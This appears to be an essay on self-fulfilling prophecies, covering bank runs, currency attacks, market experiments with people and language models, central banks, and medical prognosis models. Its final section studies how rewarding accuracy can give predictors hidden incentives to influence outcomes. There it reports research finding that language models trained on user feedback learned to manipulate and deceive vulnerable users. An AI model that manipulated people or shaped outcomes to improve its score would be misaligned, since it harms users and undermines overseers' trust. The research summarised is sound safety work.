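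Moving from one outcome to the other takes a large change in beliefs, so Diamond argues that a run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see, and believe others have seen too. A newspaper story can trigger a run even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect others to act on it. Economists call a trigger unrelated to the bank's finances a "sunspot".

Diamond and Dybvig also study how to prevent a run. A bank could stop paying out after the 25th withdrawal. Patient depositors would then be sure of their $1.81 whatever the others did, and would have no reason to run. This works if the bank knows how many people really need cash. When that number is uncertain, government deposit insurance works better in their model.

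Governments can face the same problem with their own debts. A government that must repay 100 billion euros this month but has only 60 billion can repay if investors expect it to and lend it the rest, but will default if they expect a default and refuse to lend. In July 2012, during the euro area's debt crisis, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank then announced a programme for buying government bonds. Spanish and Italian borrowing costs fell sharply, although the bank never bought a bond under the programme. Many economists infer that the panic had been partly self-fulfilling. This is not conclusive, because a credible guarantee would also reassure lenders whose fears were well founded.

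### When private information leaves one equilibrium

A model with two equilibria cannot predict which one will occur. Morris and Shin, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, argued that the second equilibrium may come from the unrealistic assumption that everybody knows the state of the economy exactly and knows that everybody else knows it. Theorists call models that drop this assumption "global games".

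In a common version, a central bank defends a fixed exchange rate. Let θ be the currency's strength. The bank abandons the fixed rate if the share of speculators who attack is at least θ. Attacking costs each speculator 0.4 and brings in 1 if the currency falls. Suppose everyone knows that θ is 0.7. If everyone attacks, the currency falls and the attackers profit. If nobody attacks, the rate holds, and a lone attacker would lose money. Both outcomes are possible whenever θ is between 0 and 1.

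Now suppose that each speculator sees θ with a small private error. A speculator whose estimate is exactly on the borderline between attacking and holding back cannot tell whether it is higher or lower than most, so any share of attackers from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. She therefore expects a currency of strength θ to fall with probability 1 − θ. She is indifferent only if this probability equals the cost of 0.4, so the borderline is 0.6. Weaker currencies fall and stronger ones survive, and no other pattern of beliefs is consistent.

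The reason is a chain of inferences. Below a strength of 0 the currency collapses by itself, so speculators with very low estimates attack whatever the others do. Speculators with slightly higher estimates expect those attacks and attack too, and so on up. A similar chain runs down from currencies too strong to fall, and the two meet at a single estimate, below which speculators attack and above which they don't. *Speculative attacks* uses this step-by-step elimination to extend the result to a broader class of probability distributions, and finds that it holds even if speculators can react to sunspots (random signals unrelated to economic fundamentals).

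With a single equilibrium, economists can analyze a policy's effects. Morris and Shin find that the outcome depends on the cost of speculation and the amount of money that can move quickly, as well as on the economy's condition. In the example above, raising the cost of an attack from 0.4 to 0.5 would save currencies with strengths between 0.5 and 0.6.

The argument fails if speculators share sufficiently good public information. Roldan, in *Macroeconomic Applications of Global Games*, gives the exact condition for a single equilibrium:

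β ≥ α²/2π,

where β is the precision of private information and α the precision of public information. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the typical error. If a published forecast of θ has a typical error of 0.2, private errors of up to about 0.1 leave one equilibrium. If the forecaster improves and halves the public error, private errors have to be below about 0.025. A more accurate public forecast can therefore bring self-fulfilling panics back, because each reader knows that the others have read it. Market prices are public too. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that several equilibria can return when speculators can watch a price that reflects what the others privately know.

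### Markets in the laboratory

Economists can observe whether people find the fixed point by paying them to forecast a price that their own forecasts determine. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment of this kind in Amsterdam, with 78 participants, most of them students, in 13 markets of six people. In each of 50 rounds, participants forecast the next price. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the price equation or each other's forecasts. A perfect forecast earned half a euro, and the payment fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7.

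Six of the markets used the wheat equation above. In the other seven, higher forecasts raised the price, as happens when investors buy shares that they expect to go up:

p = (20/21)(pᵉ + 3) + noise.

The fixed point is 60 in both, and a change in the average forecast moves the price by the same amount, in opposite directions.

In the wheat-like markets, where feedback is negative, prices swung widely at first and then settled close to 60, well before the tenth round in most groups. Participants in the share-like markets agreed with one another much sooner. Most participants in a typical group were forecasting within 5 per cent of the price by the fourth round, compared with the eighth round in the wheat-like markets. But the price they agreed on was often wrong. It drifted slowly around 60, and in some groups it had not clearly settled by the end.

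The payments explain much of the difference. If everybody forecasts 30, the price in a share-like market is about 31.4 and everyone earns 96 per cent of the maximum, while the price in a wheat-like market is about 88.6 and nobody earns anything. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, describes a group with positive feedback that settled on a price near 30 within two or three rounds, and calls such forecasts "almost self-fulfilling". The participants could not see one another's forecasts, yet their errors were strongly correlated, a case Muth had set aside. Rewarding accuracy corrected their forecasts only where a shared mistake greatly reduced their earnings.

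In a related experiment that Hommes and others published in 2008, participants forecast a share price two rounds ahead. Bubbles formed in five of the six markets. The share's fundamental value, meaning the value of its expected dividends, was again 60, but prices peaked at about 790 on average.

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated both Amsterdam market experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. With negative feedback, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds to settle and GPT-3.5 took about 25. With positive feedback, both models followed trends, as people had, but individual agents differed less from one another than people do.

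*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 newer models in the 2008 market. When all six traders used the same model, five models produced bubbles, seven produced none but mostly made biased forecasts, and three (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. When six different models traded in one market, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm, even though only two of the six formed bubbles on their own.

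A forecast of 60 is rational only if the others forecast 60 too. Saxena and colleagues placed Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that follows trends. Gemini began by forecasting 60 but earned less than it could have, and it switched to predicting the other agents' forecasts. It earned 536 points a round, while the Qwen agents earned 388, but bubbles formed and burst faster than in a market of six Qwens. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously and earned 320, and bubbles in its markets took longer to form. Some of the stronger models recognised the experiment from their training data, and Gemini sometimes cited the price equation, which was not in its instructions. Its success may therefore come partly from knowledge that a human participant would lack.

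### Central banks

Central banks publish some forecasts to make them come true. A shopkeeper who expects prices to rise by 2 per cent will raise her own by about as much, and her staff will ask for a similar pay rise. If everybody expects 6 per cent, inflation will move towards 6 per cent for the same reason. Inflation targets, which New Zealand pioneered around 1990, are meant to settle expectations on one figure. People have reason to believe the target because the central bank can back it up by raising interest rates when inflation goes above it.

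Statements about future interest rates, or "forward guidance", are more ambiguous. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve said that economic conditions would probably warrant exceptionally low rates until at least mid-2013. A business could read this as a forecast that the economy would stay weak, and cut its investment. It could also read it as a promise to keep borrowing cheap even after a recovery began, and invest more. In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and co-authors called the forecast "Delphic" guidance, after the Greek oracle, and the commitment "Odyssean" guidance, after Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast. A commitment is harder to make believable, because the central bank will be tempted to raise rates once the recovery arrives.

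Economists disagree about whether central bank announcements change private forecasts by revealing what the bank knows. Textbook theory implies that an unexpected rate rise lowers forecasts of growth. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson measured surprises in interest rates in the half-hour around Federal Reserve announcements, and reported in 2018 that forecasters became more optimistic about growth after a surprise rise. They called this an "information effect", in which forecasters infer that the bank has seen signs of a stronger economy.

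In 2023, Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson offered another explanation, that the Federal Reserve and forecasters respond independently to the same economic news. A strong jobs report, for example, can lead the Fed to raise rates by more than markets expected and lead forecasters to raise their growth estimates. When Bauer and Swanson accounted for news published before the Fed's announcements, the evidence for an information effect largely disappeared, and their own survey of forecasters gave it little support. These findings weaken the case that the announcements themselves made forecasters more optimistic, but they don't rule out an effect on particular occasions.

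Influence also runs in the other direction, when a central bank sets its policy by private forecasts. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford warned against relying on this in 1997. For a simple version of their argument, suppose that inflation will exceed its target by s − r, where s is a shock that private forecasters can see and r is the bank's rate rise. The bank sees only their forecast F, and sets r = kF. The forecasters allow for this, so F = s − kF, which gives

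F = s/(1 + k).

With a shock of 5 and k = 4, the forecast is 1 and the bank raises rates by 4, leaving inflation 1 point too high. With k = 99, the forecast is only 0.05. The better the policy works, the less the bank can learn about the shock from the forecast. If the policy worked perfectly, the forecast would always equal the target and the bank would have nothing to react to. A larger k also magnifies errors. A mistake of 0.1 in measuring the forecast shifts the interest rate by 0.4 when k = 4 and by 9.9 when k = 99. Bernanke and Woodford also showed that rules of this kind can allow several equilibria. They concluded that a central bank should use private forecasts to supplement its own model of the economy, not replace it.

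### A theory that made prices fit it

Economic theories can influence markets in the same way as forecasts. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's main example is the formula for pricing options that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published in 1973. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. When an options exchange opened in Chicago that year, prices often differed considerably from the formula's values. Traders began to carry printed sheets of these values onto the trading floor, buying options priced below them and selling options priced above them. Their trades pushed prices towards the formula's values, and by the mid-1980s the two matched closely.

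*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises MacKenzie's distinction between degrees of performativity. Performativity is "generic" if people use a model, "effective" if using it changes what they do, and "Barnesian" if using it makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie argues that option pricing became Barnesian. But trading costs also fell in those years, which made the formula's assumption of free and continuous trading more realistic. The formula might therefore have fitted better even without the traders' sheets.

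Option prices stopped fitting the formula after 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than 20 per cent, which is practically impossible under the formula's assumptions. Since then, options that protect against a crash have cost more than the formula implies. MacKenzie suggests that the use of option theory contributed to the crash. Many funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the theory that sells as the market falls, and these sales added to the fall. He calls this "counterperformativity", meaning that using a model makes the world less like it. How much the sales contributed remains disputed, but a rule that is safe for one small fund can destabilise a market if many large funds follow it.

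### A recognised oracle

A single investor can have a similar effect if enough people follow him. The legal scholar Saul Levmore (2026) gives the example of Warren Buffett, whose long record leads people to treat his choices as public predictions. If Buffett buys a share at $30, his purchase and his imitators' may push the price to $33. Buying at $33 can still be sensible, because he presumably expected a gain of more than 10 per cent. His prediction therefore helps to fulfil itself at first, though the price will fall back if the company's profits disappoint.

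Levmore argues that a warning from Buffett may also defeat itself. Suppose Buffett says that private equity, which invests in companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange, is overpriced. Investors withdraw, and the value of private-equity firms falls as predicted. With less money, the firms back only their best prospects. A firm that backed five investments returning 14, 12, 10, 6 and 3 per cent would average 9 per cent. If it could fund only the first three, it would average 12 per cent. Buffett would then look mistaken, because returns rose after he warned that they were poor.

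The argument assumes that the firms can tell good prospects from bad ones, and that investors follow the oracle without anticipating the rebound. Levmore expects the effect to fade as investors learn from repetition to anticipate it. He also concedes that it would be hard to test, since nobody can measure the risk of young private companies well. If Levmore is right, investors who judge an oracle by later returns may abandon the oracle over a warning that was correct when it was given.

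## When does a medical prognosis bring itself about?

Doctors may restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest, but the patient may stay in a coma because the brain went too long without oxygen. If tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage, the doctors and the family may agree to withdraw life support. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) describe such a patient, a 62-year-old they call Hans. They think letting him die can be highly reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because a patient who could have recovered dies after life support is withdrawn, just like one who could not.

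The hospital then records the death, which makes the forecast look correct. In the reaction function, the probability of death jumps to nearly 1 once the forecast is bleak enough for doctors to withdraw life support. Doctors who see many such deaths may grow too confident in pessimistic forecasts, and researchers who check a new brain test against the records may overestimate its accuracy.

In 2021, two European medical societies, one for resuscitation and one for intensive care, issued the guidelines that most recent research uses. They advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before judging a comatose patient's prognosis, and to consider it poor only if at least two tests give unfavourable results. The tests include the pupils' response to light, the brain's electrical activity (EEG) and a blood marker of nerve damage. If fewer than two results are unfavourable, the prognosis is uncertain,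 and doctors should keep observing the patient and test again.

### How many patients might have recovered?

A trial that withdrew life support at random would be very hard to defend, so researchers look for similar patients whose treatment continued. One registry included 459 patients whose doctors withdrew life support within three days and 1,162 whose doctors did not. NEJM reports that 43 per cent of those 1,162 recovered with good brain function. But doctors withdraw early from the patients who look worst, so this figure overstates how many of the 459 would have recovered with continued treatment. *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* reports that 21 per cent of the patients matched to the early-withdrawal group recovered well. Using a statistical model, researchers estimated that 19 per cent of the patients who died after early withdrawal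 would have recovered well if treatment had continued.

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, asked what happens when doctors wait for 72 hours. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, typically after about six days. They matched these patients with others from hospitals in South Korea and Italy where withdrawal is rare. The patients in each pair had the same number of unfavourable test results and a similar estimated risk of withdrawal, based on age, the time taken to restart the heart and other factors. They defined a good recovery as being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

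| Matched patients | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery with continued treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more unfavourable results, Korea | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more unfavourable results, Italy | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| Any number of unfavourable results, Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 |
| Any number of unfavourable results, Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 |

Withdrawing life support apparently prevented good recoveries only among patients with fewer than two unfavourable test results. In the larger Korean comparison, 298 patients stayed on life support. None of the 150 with two or more unfavourable results recovered well, while 55 of the other 148 (37 per cent) did. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that about 18 per cent of all the trial patients who died after withdrawal would otherwise have recovered well.

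The estimate depends on the matching. Doctors at the bedside may have noticed signs of severe damage that no database recorded, and the trials and the registries differed in their patients and their care. Few of the Korean and Italian patients resembled those whose doctors were most likely to withdraw life support. A broader comparison casts some doubt on the estimate but does not refute it. When the researchers matched all eligible patients, whether or not their doctors had withdrawn life support, 31 to 32 per cent recovered well both in the trials and in the countries where withdrawal is rare. But losing 88 recoveries among the trials' 2,768 eligible patients would lower the overall rate by only about three percentage points, and differences in care could easily offset a drop that small.

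Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, had 38 specialists review 1,431 deaths at one American centre, with three or four specialists reviewing each death. About 60 per cent of these patients had died after withdrawal of life support for neurological reasons, and the rest from organ failure or another arrest. Each specialist separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued treatment. In 36 per cent of cases all the reviewers put the chance below 1 per cent, in 16 per cent they all put it at 1 per cent or more, and in 48 per cent they disagreed. But in 86 per cent of cases they all put it below 10 per cent.

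The specialists' judgement may be biased, because they knew that the patients had died and had gained their experience in a field where withdrawing life support hides mistaken prognoses. Without that judgement, the records leave a wide range for how many patients could have recovered. About 26 per cent of the centre's comatose patients woke and survived. The figure would have been 86 per cent if all 1,431 deaths were of patients who would have recovered with continued treatment.

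Evidence from patients who stayed on life support suggests that a clearly bad prognosis is usually right. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* reports that the European method produced no falsely pessimistic forecasts in two Korean cohorts, although it identified only about 60 per cent of the patients who did badly. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 German patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. None of the 16 with two or more unfavourable results by day 14 recovered well. With only 16 patients, there would be a nearly one in five chance of seeing no good recoveries even if the true rate were 10 per cent.

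Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because doctors had withdrawn life support earlier. On every test, these patients' results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who had a poor outcome despite continued treatment. This is evidence against widespread premature withdrawal in those hospitals. The study also supports waiting, because a prognosis based on the first EEG would have been falsely bleak for 10 per cent of the patients who recovered, while one based on the last EEG in the first two weeks would have been falsely bleak for none.

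### Training models on these records

De-Arteaga and Elmer (2022), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, describe four ways in which machine learning can reproduce or worsen self-fulfilling prognoses. Medical records omit many treatment decisions, so a model may attribute a death to the patient's condition when it resulted from a doctor's pessimism. Doctors and models can also reinforce each other's predictions. For example, an undecided doctor may withdraw life support after seeing a bleak score, and the death then becomes training data for the next model. A model's errors can start new prophecies that no doctor previously believed. Finally, a forecast that was once right can become self-fulfilling as medicine improves.

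*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example of the last of these. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. Its model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Better machines might later save some of these patients, but the hospital will not find out because it never puts them on ECMO.

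### How an accurate model can do harm

A model can do harm even if its predictions were correct when doctors started using it. Suppose a hospital treats everyone, and its patients fall into two groups of equal size. In group A, 40 per cent survive, and in group B, 80 per cent do. A model predicts these figures exactly. To save a scarce treatment for the patients most likely to survive, doctors stop giving it to group A, whose survival rate falls to 20 per cent.

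| | Before deployment | After deployment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, A and B | 40% and 80% | 40% and 80% | 20% and 80% |
| Actual survival, A and B | 40% and 80% | 20% and 80% | 20% and 80% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average squared error | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The AUC is a standard measure of discrimination, or how well a model separates patients with different outcomes. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It improves because the gap between the groups has widened. The model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, worsens at first, but retraining restores it. The retrained model is performatively stable because doctors keep withholding treatment from group A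 and the next year's data match the prediction of 20 per cent. The model has improved on every measure of accuracy in the table, but one in ten patients has died who would otherwise have lived.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the general conditions for this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature x, and doctors treat those whose predicted probability of an outcome Y = 1 exceeds a threshold. They assume that doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was deployed and treat only one of the two groups afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment. This standard is looser than a fixed point, because the model in the example meets it while predicting 40 per cent survival for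 a group in which 20 per cent survive.

Write Y₁ for a patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it. A model is certain to be self-fulfilling in this sense if no group's outcome is completely certain and

p(Y₁ = 1 | x) ≥ p(Y₀ = 1 | x) for both values of x.

If Y = 1 stands for survival, this means that treatment never lowers either group's chance of surviving. The model is harmful if it leads doctors to stop treating a group that the treatment helps, or to start treating a group that it hurts. A model that meets both conditions does harm while its AUC holds steady or rises. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the old records, so a successful validation study does not rule out this harm.

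Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes improved or worsened. But how to interpret the change depends on what doctors did before.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
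| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration can also mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference to outcomes. A model that stays calibrated without retraining has therefore had no effect on outcomes.

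They support the theory with simulations, in which harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects, but they do not show how often this happens in real hospitals. Real models use many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. The definition of harm also counts only the predicted outcome, so a policy that spares dying patients a burdensome treatment but slightly shortens their lives would count as harmful, even though some patients would prefer it.

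### When a warning prevents the event

Retraining causes a different error when doctors act on a warning and succeed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can follow them up at home. If this works, high-risk patients appear in the next training set as people who stayed well.

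*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a probability of 0.8 if nobody intervenes and 0.25 if somebody does, and people intervene when the forecast is above 0.5. Suppose that the event is a return to hospital. The first model predicts 0.8, so staff follow the patients up and 25 per cent return. The retrained model predicts 0.25, so staff leave similar patients alone and 80 per cent return. With further retraining, the forecast keeps alternating between 0.8 and 0.25, as in the example of the central bank's rescue threshold.

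Matthew Sperrin and colleagues warned in 2019 that the success of prognostic models could undermine them in this way. In 2021 James Liley and colleagues showed that repeated updating can make risk scores swing between two values, as in this example, or settle on a value that already includes the effect of acting on the score. Even if the settled value is accurate, a doctor who mistakes it for the patient's risk without extra care might wrongly decide that the extra care is unnecessary.

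### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to find out whether comatose patients would recover is to keep them all on life support, but some may survive with severe disability. In the comparison by Lagebrant and colleagues, this happened to 15 per cent of the matched Korean patients with two or more unfavourable results and 25 per cent of the Italians. Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication* notes that clinicians consider some self-fulfilling prophecies unavoidable because the alternative would keep some people alive in conditions they would never have accepted.

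A model can instead predict the outcome under a stated treatment. In Boeken's example it would give two figures, 0.8 without intervention and 0.25 with it, and both would stay correct whatever people decided. Whether a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would report both honestly is a separate problem. But van Amsterdam and colleagues say that such models need large, detailed randomised trials, or records in which no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors almost always withdraw life support from a certain kind of patient, their records contain very little evidence about what continued treatment would do.

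Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to test whether a model helps patients. Some caregivers, chosen at random, can use the model and others cannot, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes rather than the accuracy of the predictions. In the two-group example, researchers would find 50 per cent survival with the model and 60 per cent without it. These trials are slow and expensive, and updating the model later may require another trial. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the result.

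Liley and others have also proposed a held-out group of patients for whom doctors receive no score. The model doesn't influence these patients' outcomes, so they provide cleaner data for retraining. But if the model is useful, these patients lose its benefit, and a larger group improves the next model while denying more patients the current one. A held-out group also doesn't remove the effect of doctors' own pessimism. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That deprives nobody of care, but it leaves less data to learn from, and somebody has to work out which outcomes to discount.

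Researchers evaluating a new test can hide its results from the treating doctors, so the test cannot lead them to withdraw life support. The doctors will still act on other tests, and if the new test tends to agree with those, it will still look more accurate than it is. Hiding results also keeps possibly useful information from doctors and families. Goetze and colleagues could not hide results because their tests were part of routine care. Blinding in clinical trials often has another purpose. In the trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside physician judges the prognosis without knowing which treatment the patient received, and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. This blinding keeps the comparison between treatments fair but does not test whether the prognosis was right.

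Current guidance on coma mainly advises doctors to wait and to combine several tests. The trial protocol in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* doesn't allow life-sustaining treatment to be withdrawn on neurological grounds alone before 72 hours. Guidance on medical software addresses the problem less. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency recommend monitoring after deployment that centres on predictive performance. A regulator who checked only the AUC would approve the model that cut survival from 60 to 50 per cent, and might withdraw a model whose warnings had kept patients out of hospital.

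## Does rewarding accuracy teach a predictor to influence events?

The hospital model in the two-group example became more accurate because doctors acted on its predictions and more patients died, but nobody had trained it to have that effect. The worry about oracles is that a system rewarded for accuracy will learn to choose predictions for their effects.

The worry that rewarding accuracy teaches a predictor to influence events combines three claims, which *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates. An incentive to influence events is "present" if influence would improve the predictor's score. It is "revealed" if the training method, given enough data and capacity, would produce a predictor that exploits the incentive more often than chance. It is "pursued" if the trained system exploits it. An incentive that is present but not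 revealed is "hidden".

Mathematics alone can show that rewarding accuracy can create an incentive to influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved this for strictly proper scoring rules, and Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of an expert advising a user. Influence can also improve a score without anything aiming for it. In the box experiments of Naito and Shirado, the version that always predicted "both boxes" became more accurate without learning anything. Selecting whichever version improved most would have rewarded that influence.

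### What training rewards

Most predictors learn from a fixed record of past cases. The developer compares the model's prediction for each case with what happened and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The prediction can't change a past outcome, so it can reduce the error only by matching that outcome more closely. For example, on tosses of the original coin that no forecast had influenced, a forecast of 0.833 had a higher error than a forecast of 0.7.

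Outcomes that occur after deployment reflect the predictor's influence, but training on them does not automatically reward that influence. This is why retraining left the coin forecaster at 0.75 rather than 0.833.

Influencing events becomes an advantage when somebody compares predictors by their results after deployment. For example, a developer might have two versions of the coin forecaster, one that announces 0.75 and one that announces 0.833.

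| Tosses used for the comparison | Error of the 0.75 version | Error of the 0.833 version |
|---|---|---|
| Both scored on tosses made after announcing 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Both scored on tosses made after announcing 0.833 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |
| Each scored on tosses made after its own announcement | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

When both versions are scored on the same tosses, the one closer to the true probability wins, because both benefit from any predictability that an announcement creates. The exaggerating version wins only when each version is scored on its own tosses. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can easily overlook a case of this. If developers choose among copies of a model saved at different stages of training by comparing their error after deployment, they reward influence even if every training step used fixed data.

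### Other routes to influence

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to use its influence without anyone training it directly on the effects of its predictions. One is selection of the kind in the table. A developer might do this on purpose, or it might happen unplanned in a market as customers move to the forecaster with the best record.

A predictor might also search by considering several possible answers, estimating the score each would earn, and giving the one with the highest estimate. Designers might build it that way, or training might produce a model that does this internally. If its estimates include readers' reactions, it can arrive at 0.833 for the coin without anyone having rewarded it for influence.

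Another possibility is that a predictor generalises badly from historical data. Rubi and Johannes point out that such data contain no cases in which the predictor's own answer affected the outcome. They call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. On old coin tosses, both give 0.7 and have the same error, so the developer cannot tell them apart and training favours neither. The two may start to differ only when people read their answers.

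Rubi and Johannes think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default. They find it more plausible that training produces a myopic predictor, which tries to make each prediction accurate without considering later ones. It would not accept a worse score now to make the halfway coin more predictable later. It could still exaggerate a forecast when that immediately improves its score, or pick the most predictable of several self-fulfilling answers.

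Hudson's remaining route is a catch-all for any process other than gradient-based training that developers may one day use to build powerful models. Of the four routes, selection has the clearest experimental support.

### Tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system causes in its own data. They do not regard all such shifts as bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts. They built two very simple environments to test which training methods lead a system to exploit a shift that its designers did not intend it to use.

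In one example, a learner predicts two numbers in every round. Both are random with an average of zero, so the best predictions for the current round are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but lets the learner predict the first number without error in the next. If the variance of the first number is above 0.25, a learner that does this every round has a lower error in the long run.

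Learners trained only by gradient descent almost never made the sacrifice. The researchers then added population-based training, which many developers use to tune learning rates and other settings. This method trains several learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the copies' settings. The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals the learners often predicted more than 0.5.

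The other environment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agents to value only the current reward, so they should always defect. Agents with ordinary training did so, but many with population-based training learned to cooperate.

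Part of the explanation is that the outer process can reward results over a longer period than the inner one. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learner that added up rewards over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it tends to have a higher reward when agents are compared, and the process copies it.

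This kind of correlation can cause the same failure without any outer process. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Giving no weight to future rewards is therefore not enough to make a learner myopic.

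As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping", in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. This has the same effect as scoring the two coin forecasters on shared tosses. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen in ordinary training in both environments, but with ten learners and one-step intervals, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

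### Recommender systems and language models

The same researchers simulated a news site whose recommender predicts which type of article each visitor will click and displays that type at the top of the page. Seeing a type of article increases a visitor's interest in it. Visitors return more often if they like what they see at the top, and less often if they don't. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning what visitors like, by changing what they like, or by keeping only the visitors who are easy to predict.

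In 20 paired runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of visitors faster, and their interests both faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of visitor remained. Greater accuracy alone might explain these differences, so the researchers also compared runs at equal accuracy. The audience changed more with population-based training than without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when accuracy was below that level. Context swapping did not work in this experiment.

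This simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase how much a recommender changes its users, even when the stated goal stays the same. It does not show how much real recommenders change their users, because Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation. Real platforms often choose between versions of a recommender by trying each on a separate group of users. This resembles the last row of the coin table if the trial lasts long enough for the users to change.

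Recent work on real platforms has studied the feedback loop more than the incentive. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a platform that underestimates a user's interest in a category and so rarely shows it, which gives the user little chance to reveal the interest. A temporary campaign that puts the category into the feed produces new evidence, and if the platform trains on that evidence, the feed stays different after the campaign ends. A recommender's data can therefore have a lasting effect on its own later behaviour because the recommender has learned the user's tastes more accurately, without any steering.

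Language models can learn to manipulate people when their reward depends on people's reactions. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. But these experiments rewarded approval, which a model can gain by flattery or deceit, rather than accuracy. A model rewarded for accuracy can gain from influencing people only when their behaviour affects the outcome it predicts.

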